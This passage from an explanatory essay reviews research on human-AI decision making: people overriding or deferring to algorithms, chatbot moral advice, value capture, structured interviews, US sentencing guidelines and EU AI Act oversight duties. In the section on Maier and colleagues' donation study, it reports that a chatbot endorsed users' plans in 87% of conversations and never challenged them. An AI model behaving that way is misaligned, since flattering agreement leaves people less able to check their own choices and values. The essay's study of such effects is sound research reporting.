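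People sometimes correct a system. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes research on child-welfare hotlines, where staff decide which reports to investigate. In one county, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap in investigation rates between Black and white children, and the staff's decisions narrowed it to 9%. Another study found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But discretion widened a racial gap in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override bail recommendations in the harsher direction for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

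Lee and colleagues tested whether advice changed decisions, not whether the decisions were good. They built two equally defensible models that each gave a score from 1 to 10 to 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and the researchers chose at random which score the admissions officers would see. When the models disagreed, applicants whose higher score was shown were admitted only 0.42 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

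The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or used them but ignored small differences. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation. The result offers limited reassurance, because the data can't rule out an effect of one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of that size would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

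### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied the opposite failure in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

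Most participants could consult a chatbot while they worked. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles people solved. For the second experiment, the figures with a chatbot cover only the 315 people, out of 485, who used it at least twice.

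| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Bad advice therefore left people worse off than no advice, and it didn't make them less confident. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot reported 77% confidence on average, compared with 65% for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

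Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with handing over part of a task while continuing to think, as someone does with a calculator. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people without payment or feedback rejected 20%. But they also did better when the chatbot was right, so the gap in accuracy between good and bad advice narrowed only from 38 percentage points to 36. The same people received both the payment and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which one helped.

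"Surrender" is a harsh word for some of this behaviour. In the first two experiments nobody told people which answers were wrong, and someone who finds a puzzle hard may sensibly trust a source that is usually reliable. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. That defence is weaker for people who received feedback. They could learn from it that the chatbot was often wrong, but they still accepted 58% of its wrong answers.

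Feedback may also help explain why Dietvorst and colleagues found the opposite problem. Their participants saw the model make wrong predictions about one student after another, while most of Shaw and Nave's participants were never told when the chatbot was wrong. The chatbot also gave a plausible explanation with each answer, but the model gave only a number.

### Do people and AI do better together?

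Even an adviser that is often wrong can be useful. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people without it. Let *a* be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. If people relied on it to the same extent whatever its record, they would break even when

71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) = 45.8

which gives an *a* of about 0.36. For people with payment and feedback, who solved 64.2% of the puzzles by themselves, the same calculation gives about 0.53. The better people are on their own, the more accurate an adviser has to be before it helps them.

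In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people were paired with AI. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better partner alone. Compared with the better partner, pairs tended to gain when that partner was the person and lose when it was the AI. They also tended to lose on tasks that involved choosing between options, and did better when creating something, such as a piece of text.

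One explanation is that people who know a task well can tell when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, though human supervisors often seem unable to do this. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

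Some people can improve on a system even when people on average do not, as the best bail judges did. But AI has become much more capable since most of the experiments in the meta-analysis were run. If the pattern still holds, adding a person to a decision will increasingly make the predictions worse, and the case for involving that person will depend more on what they contribute to the values behind the decision.

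### Advice on moral questions

Puzzles with a correct answer can't show how advice affects people's reasoning from values. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* describes an early experiment that came closer to showing this. People read a statement written by ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five, and their own judgements tended to follow it. Yet 80% of them said the statement had not influenced them.

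People may not need much of an argument to change their minds. *Justification optional*, a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people, found that they accepted a chatbot's moral advice no more readily with reasons than without, even when they thought it came from a human moral adviser. Perhaps people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of the choice.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) studied advice about everyday conflicts between helping oneself and helping others. In the first study, people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI but found both equally persuasive. In the second, a chatbot that had given irrelevant and inappropriate answers was just as persuasive as one that had given good answers. In the third, a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one without reasons, though absurd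 reasons may have made it less persuasive. People seem to have checked that the advice wasn't ridiculous without checking whether it was right.

Landes and colleagues think it matters whether people consider the reasons behind advice, even when the advice is good. Someone who just takes a friend's word that eating meat is wrong doesn't understand why it might be wrong, and won't know what to think when a new case comes up. If she weighs the friend's reasons and finds them convincing, the judgement is her own. A chatbot can help her in the same way, but only if she thinks about its reasons.

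Other evidence suggests the influence can be large. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading an AI's arguments against it. No comparison group read a person's arguments, so the study can't show whether the AI was more persuasive than a person.

All of these studies asked people what they thought about a dilemma. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, instead asked people to make a decision that could cost them money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

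| | Average donation |
|---|---|
| After talking to a chatbot | £25.80 |
| After talking to a person | £28.30 |
| No advice | £30.40 |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance. People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations depended mostly on what they had planned to give before the conversation.

The chatbot may have had little effect because it seldom disagreed with anyone. It endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged it. When the researchers asked the same chatbot how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers.

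This fits the other studies better than it first appears to. In several of them, the researchers chose advice or arguments that favoured a particular view, and people often moved towards it. Maier and colleagues let the chatbot talk freely, and it mostly supported what people already wanted. Such a chatbot is less likely to replace a person's values, but it is also little help in checking them. For example, a woman who plans to keep the whole prize may come away more certain that she is being fair.

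### Losing the skill to check

A person who relies on a system for long enough may become less able to spot its mistakes. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. It examined doctors in Poland who check patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI to help find the growths, the doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28% to 22%. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

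Landes and colleagues raise the possibility of a similar decline in moral judgement. Their experiments can't show whether this happens, because they measured only immediate changes of mind. Such a decline would also be harder to detect than one in medical skill, because researchers can count missed growths but have no agreed list of the moral considerations people should notice.

### When the measure becomes the value

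The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a subtler change that he calls *value capture*. Someone whose values are rich and hard to state enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually as a number, and she begins to reason from the simplified version instead. For example, a man who starts running for his health ends up caring about the step count on his watch, or a student who wanted to understand history ends up wanting high marks.

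Nguyen distinguishes value capture from responding to an incentive. A student who chases marks only because employers ask for them still knows what she would rather be doing, but once her values have been captured, she no longer sees a difference between chasing marks and doing what she wants. He argues that this is a loss because institutions design their measures to work for everyone, so they leave out whatever is hard to count or varies from person to person. People who adopt such a measure as their own goal stop adapting their values to their own lives.

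Suppose the accountant takes the bank job, and the bank sends her a monthly score for the fees she brings in. After two years she judges each month by her score. If she filled in her table again, she might give pay a weight of 8 and free time 0. The new weights wouldn't feel wrong to her, because her gut reaction would have changed along with them. In this respect value capture is more serious than accepting a wrong answer to a puzzle, since it also affects the feelings she would use to check the answer.

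One reply is that people easily bend vague values to suit themselves, and a fixed measure makes this harder. Maier and colleagues cite two lines of research in support. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, people dividing money were less generous when they could avoid finding out how their choice would affect the other person, and many chose not to find out. In experiments that Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed in 1997, people assigned to opposite sides of a lawsuit read the same facts, but those playing the injured party thought a much larger payment was fair. A payment scale agreed before anyone knew their side would have made it harder for them to favour themselves.

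The override studies also support the reply. Most of the bail judges would have been more accurate if they had followed the score, and without a measure of misconduct nobody could have identified the few who improved on it. A judge who is free to weigh "everything that matters" can give weight to a defendant's race without admitting it to herself or anyone else.

But this is an argument for holding people to a measure, and people can be held to a measure without coming to value it for its own sake. A judge can accept that the rate of misconduct among defendants she releases shows how well she predicts, and still believe that jailing people before trial is a harm the rate doesn't include. Nguyen's objection applies once she forgets that harm. His case rests mainly on examples and argument, so it is hard to say how often this happens. Some changes that look like value capture may also be improvements.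 For example, a man who starts out counting his steps may discover that he loves walking.

The accountant could ask herself what the bank's score leaves out. If she thinks of the choir and misses it, the score hasn't replaced her values. If she no longer cares about it, the score may have captured her values or she may have changed her mind, and she can't tell which from how she feels now. But she could at least look at her old table, where she gave free time a weight of 2, and ask what has happened since to change that.

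## How should a decision process combine calculation and feeling?

The accountant's old table is a useful check because she filled it in before she joined the bank. A judgement's value as evidence depends partly on when someone makes it. Designers of decision processes disagree about when to ask people what they feel. Some ask before anyone has looked at the options, some only after the scoring is finished, and some at every stage.

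### Listing aims before options

In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, Ralph Keeney (1994), who helped to develop trade-off questions, proposes that people start a decision by asking what they value. He thinks most people wrongly wait for a problem to arise, collect the available options and only then ask how to judge them. Officials setting air pollution standards, for example, usually compare the parts per million of each pollutant. If they first asked what people cared about, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

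The accountant started by comparing two job offers. If she had started with her aims, she might have written down "sing in a choir" and then asked the bank for a shorter week, which neither employer had offered.

Value-focused thinking uses feeling early, as a source of aims, and is meant to stop people leaving out things they care about, which they often do. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list everything that would matter to them in choosing a business school, a choice they had recently made. The students then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28. The 62 who completed the task properly ticked 13.6 items on average, but had thought of only 6.0 of those themselves. When they ranked the items, 71% had left at least one of their top five off their own list, and 10% had left off the most important one.

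Some students may have ticked items only because they sounded sensible. This explains the rankings less well, because a student who puts an item in her top five rates it above most of what she wrote down herself.

Simple prompts can help people identify what they want from a decision. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), 20 doctoral students listed their aims in choosing a dissertation topic, then tried again under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". They listed 7.25 aims on average the first time and added 4.5 more the second time, which they rated almost as important. A second attempt might have helped without the headings, so the researchers gave some MBA students headings from the start. They listed 12.7 aims, compared with 9.2 for students given a blank page. Giving students four examples instead of headings made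 no reliable difference.

These experiments measured the lists, not the decisions that followed. Some evidence suggests that a better list also leads to better options. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* found that showing people relevant aims could make up for inexperience in some kinds of decision.

A chatbot can also suggest aims, but somebody has to sort them. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert compared lists written by GPT-4o Mini with expert lists for six public and business decisions, such as how to evacuate large buildings. They gave the chatbot's lists a median of 6.25 out of 7 for being understandable but 2.75 for being complete. Keeney reviewed the chatbot's two evacuation lists and thought both were "better than most individuals could create", though not good enough to use in an analysis. Much stronger models have come out since, so the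 completeness scores are probably out of date.

The chatbot also mixed up means and ends, as people do. For self-driving cars, it listed a short response time as an end, though this matters mainly because it makes the cars safer. Such mistakes distort a weighted sum. Suppose the accountant adds "short commute" to her table with a weight of 2, but only because she wants longer evenings. Her evenings then count twice, once under free time and again under commuting. Value-focused thinking therefore takes some skill as well as time, and she still has to choose the weights.

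### Scoring first and judging last

Kahneman's experience of interviewing recruits for the Israeli army led him to allow intuition at the end of the decision process. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, and their impressions predicted poorly. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) describes how he responded in 1956 by telling interviewers to score six traits separately: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what the army then called "masculine pride".

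The average of the six scores predicted a recruit's performance better than the old impressions had. An overall impression was also useful if the interviewer formed it after scoring the traits, and the two together predicted best. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman recalls that he gave the final impression as much weight as the six traits combined. He also says the new interview was only moderately useful.

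Kahneman and his colleagues later extended this approach to business decisions and called it the *mediating assessments protocol*. In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, he said that one of its essential purposes was "to delay intuition". It has three main steps:

1. Before looking at the options, choose a handful of qualities that the decision should depend on.
2. Score each quality separately, using only the evidence about that quality. People who score the same quality should do so independently.
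3. Display all the scores together, and only then discuss the decision as a whole.

The group can stop early if it discovers something that rules an option out, such as fraud at a company it wants to buy.

Suppose a manager is choosing between two candidates, Ruth and Tom. She warms to Tom when he describes calming a furious customer. In an ordinary interview, she might then decide he is good at everything and spend the remaining time looking for confirmation. Under this process, she has to score his planning from his answers about planning, in which he mentions two missed deadlines.

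| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | 6 |
| Writing | 7 | 6 |
| Dealing with clients | 5 | 9 |
| Planning | 8 | 5 |
| Learning new systems | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Overall impression, given last | 7 | 8 |
| Average with impression counting for half | 7.0 | 7.2 |

Under the army's rule, Tom wins narrowly. The protocol has no formula for the last step, so the manager would have to decide whether Tom's skill with clients makes up for Ruth's lead on the other four qualities. If most of the job is handling complaints, it may well, and she should have emphasized client skills more from the start. If she can't explain her preference, she may simply like him. Either way, in a year she can compare the scores with how well he has done.

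Kahneman and his colleagues advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because one quality may matter more when another is present. But a free discussion at the end brings back some of the inconsistency that Dawes found. The army's method adds the final impression to the scores, which limits how much that impression can change the result.

### What the evidence on interviews shows

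The best evidence for delaying intuition comes from hiring. In a structured interview, every candidate answers questions about the same qualities and the interviewer scores the answers. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates an average correlation of 0.42 between structured interview scores and later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-rated of two random applicants will be the better worker about 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% of the time with an unstructured one.

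Structured interviews had the highest average correlation with job performance of the 25 or so selection methods that Sackett and colleagues listed, ahead of intelligence tests at 0.31. Results vary a good deal between workplaces, and in about one setting in ten the correlation for structured interviews is probably below 0.18. An influential 1998 review gave 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones, but Sackett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had often adjusted such figures upwards by too much.

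This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of waiting. Structured interviews also use better questions and treat candidates more consistently, and either could explain much of the difference. The army's result is more direct evidence that a late impression adds something, but it comes from one organisation, and Kahneman and his colleagues give no figures for it.

For business strategy, the case for the protocol still rests mainly on the analogy with hiring. One venture capital firm that adopted it told Kahneman and his colleagues that the protocol saved time and had clearly improved several investment decisions, though the researchers say measuring the effects will take years. The firm now rates each company founder against named founders it already knows, and bans any summary of the case for investing until everyone has seen all the scores. These rules demand little, except that senior people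 must keep their opinions to themselves for most of a meeting.

### Asking what each emotion is about

Feeling might be useful earlier in a decision than Kahneman allows, and for more than supplying aims. Arnaud (2010), in *The Development and Testing of an Emotion-Enabled, Structured Decision-Making Procedure*, treats emotions as "fallible resources" at every stage. An emotion usually contains a claim about the world and a claim about what matters, and he thinks people should check both. If someone is hurt because she wrongly believes a friend has snubbed her, her hurt still shows that she cares about the friendship.

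His procedure has six stages:

1. **Understand the situation.** The person lists her emotions, what each one is about, how strong it is and whether it seems appropriate.
2. **Identify values.** She looks for the values behind those emotions. She also names people she admires, envies or feels sorry for, and asks what this reveals about what she wants.
3. **Find options.** She notices what her emotions urge her to do, then looks for other possibilities.
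4. **Choose.** She compares the options with her values in a table, and uses her feelings about the result as a check.
5. **Act.** She treats her worries as a list of obstacles to plan for.
6. **Review.** She asks whether her later satisfaction or regret is a fair guide to how the choice turned out.

The fourth stage differs from Thagard's Informed Intuition, in which a person prepares carefully and then chooses by gut feeling. In Arnaud's process, the table determines the choice, and a person who feels no excitement about the result goes back to check whether the table omits something.

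He tested the procedure on ten people, most of whom had a dilemma about their careers. By their own estimates, they had already spent an average of 2,826 hours thinking about it. A coach took each person through the stages in one to three sessions. One woman felt guilty about wanting to change career again, but on reflection decided she didn't believe she had used up her chances. She also realised that she felt sorry for a colleague who seemed trapped in the same glamorous job, and this led her to reject much of what the job offered.

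Eight of the ten people reached a decision, nine became more confident, and all ten said the procedure had helped "a lot" or "very much". But these results provide little evidence about the emotional part of the procedure. When Arnaud asked about help with the emotional side, the answers were favourable but not statistically significant, and seven people praised the structure without being prompted. There was no comparison group. Arnaud coached nine of the ten, one of them jointly with a colleague, and also collected and analysed their answers.

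Satisfaction is also a poor way to tell one method from another. Arnaud cites a 2007 trial by Haim Omer and Reuven Dar that compared two very different kinds of counselling for people stuck on a decision. One had them weigh the pros and cons, and the other tried to get them to act. Clients rated their satisfaction at 8.67 out of 10 with one and 8.62 with the other.

In one of Arnaud's cases, a woman worried that she wouldn't cope with teacher training, examined the worry and decided it was exaggerated. Her first assessment seems to have been more accurate in the long run. Examining an emotion can help people correct it, but it can also lead them to dismiss a good warning. The procedure takes several hours and usually requires a coach, so it makes sense only for decisions that are worth that much trouble.

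### Showing facts instead of a verdict

When a computer does the calculating, designers also have to decide what to show the person who makes the final choice. If she sees only a score, she can't easily tell whether it already reflects something she has noticed. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, propose that the computer show her a few facts chosen for the case and leave the judgement to her. A recruiter might see the five most informative lines of each application, with different lines chosen for different applicants. She could check these facts and combine them with what she learned in the interview.

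Choosing the facts is hard because a true fact can mislead on its own. Suppose houses in a town sell for 300,000 on average, a large garden adds 40,000 and a motorway next door subtracts 40,000. A house with both is worth 300,000. A buyer who hears only about the garden will guess 340,000, but she would have guessed correctly if she had heard about neither the garden nor the motorway.

A more suspicious buyer might ask why the computer mentioned only the garden. Guo and Spiess call people *sophisticated* if they draw conclusions from the choice of facts, and *naive* if they take the facts at face value. They prove that it is NP-hard to find the best facts to show a sophisticated person, and that a system designed for sophisticated people can do extremely badly with naive ones. They therefore recommend designing for naive people, which is easier to compute and also tends to work for others.

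In a simulation using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, showing up to ten facts chosen separately for each home cut the simulated person's loss from errors by more than half, compared with showing the same ten kinds of fact every time. It also did better than showing all 43 available facts, because the computer could leave out those that would have misled the person.

This theory is promising but hasn't yet been tested on people. The main model assumes that the computer has all the information that determines how well a choice will turn out, and that it has the same goal as the person and the same beliefs about what is typical. A court's computer has no way to know whether a defendant will reoffend, so it couldn't reliably identify which facts would mislead a judge. Choosing which facts to show also gives the designer a good deal of influence. A company trying to sell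 a house could mention the garden and leave out the motorway without stating anything false.

### Four decades of federal sentencing

A decision process can also let the formula decide ordinary cases and allow people to depart from it if they record their reasons. Reviewers can then see which exceptions people made and whether they were right, as Meehl wanted. This arrangement is meant to keep decisions consistent across similar cases, and American federal courts have used a version of it since 1987.

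Until sentencing guidelines took effect in November 1987, US federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to a legal maximum. In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 judges descriptions of the same 20 offenders. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Congress created the US Sentencing Commission in 1984 to reduce such differences, and the commission wrote the guidelines.

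The guidelines use a grid with 43 levels for the seriousness of the offence and six categories for the offender's criminal record. Each of the 258 cells gives a range in months. At level 20, someone with little or no record faces 33 to 41 months, and someone in the highest category faces 70 to 87. At first judges had to stay within the range unless a case had an important feature that the Commission hadn't adequately considered, and they had to give reasons for going outside it.

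Judges' sentences became somewhat more alike under the guidelines. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) compared judges in the same courthouses, where cases were assigned more or less at random. Before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93 they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months. The guidelines cut the difference by roughly a third in percentage terms and a fifth in months, much less than supporters might have hoped from a mandatory rule.

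In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because judges were raising sentences based on facts no jury had found. The Court made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range and explain in writing any sentence outside it, but they are much freer to impose one.

Crystal Yang studied almost 400,000 defendants and found that differences between judges roughly doubled after *Booker* made the sentencing guidelines advisory. Under the mandatory system, a relatively harsh judge gave sentences about 2.8 months longer than an average judge. Judges appointed after *Booker* also followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the mandatory system. This suggests that requiring judges to follow the guidelines keeps them more consistent than requiring them to write down their reasons,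 and that the habit of following the guidelines may fade as the judges who learned it retire.

However, consistency was only one concern. The original guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, a ratio taken from a 1986 law. Most people sentenced for crack offences were Black, and the Commission itself had criticised the ratio since the 1990s. Judges who applied it faithfully were consistent with one another, but many of them thought it unjust. In 2007 the Supreme Court allowed judges to depart from the guidelines if they disagreed with the ratio, and in 2010 Congress reduced it to 18 to 1. Some of the differences that Yang measured may therefore exist because some judges corrected a bad value in the formula and others did not.

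A sentencing grid can also shift discretion from judges to prosecutors. Yang found that prosecutors contributed to the differences in sentences by choosing when to bring charges that carry a mandatory minimum, and that they seemed to consider which judge had the case. A prosecutor doesn't have to explain that choice the way a judge must explain a sentence.

In amendments that took effect in November 2025, the Commission removed most of the specific grounds for departure that it had added to the guidelines. Judges had been relying on them less and less. They now calculate the range and then go straight to the general factors that Congress listed in law, such as the seriousness of the offence and the need to protect the public. The Commission said it did not intend the change to affect sentences. We will need several years of sentencing data to see whether sentences vary more from judge to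 judge without the more detailed list.

Sentencing is the longest-running test of any of these designs, but the test measured only whether judges agreed. Sentencing has no equivalent of job performance or a blood test to show that 37 months was the right sentence. People who think the rule is wrong still have to decide how much agreement between judges matters.

### A legal duty to supervise

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Under Article 14, their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.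 For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

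Article 14 addresses both Weizenbaum's worry that nobody would be able to challenge a machine's decision and the danger that people will accept whatever the machine recommends. The costs include training staff and paying them to review cases, many of which will need no correction. The law is based on the assumption that people who can overrule a system will tend to do so in the right cases, but most of the bail judges did not.

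A company could therefore meet the duty with a well-trained reviewer whose changes make its decisions less accurate. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether the reviewer helps. A lender could measure this by recording the system's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and her reason, then comparing how often the system and the reviewer were right about whether people would repay. It would need to approve some applications that the reviewer wanted to reject, because otherwise it would never learn whether those people would have repaid.
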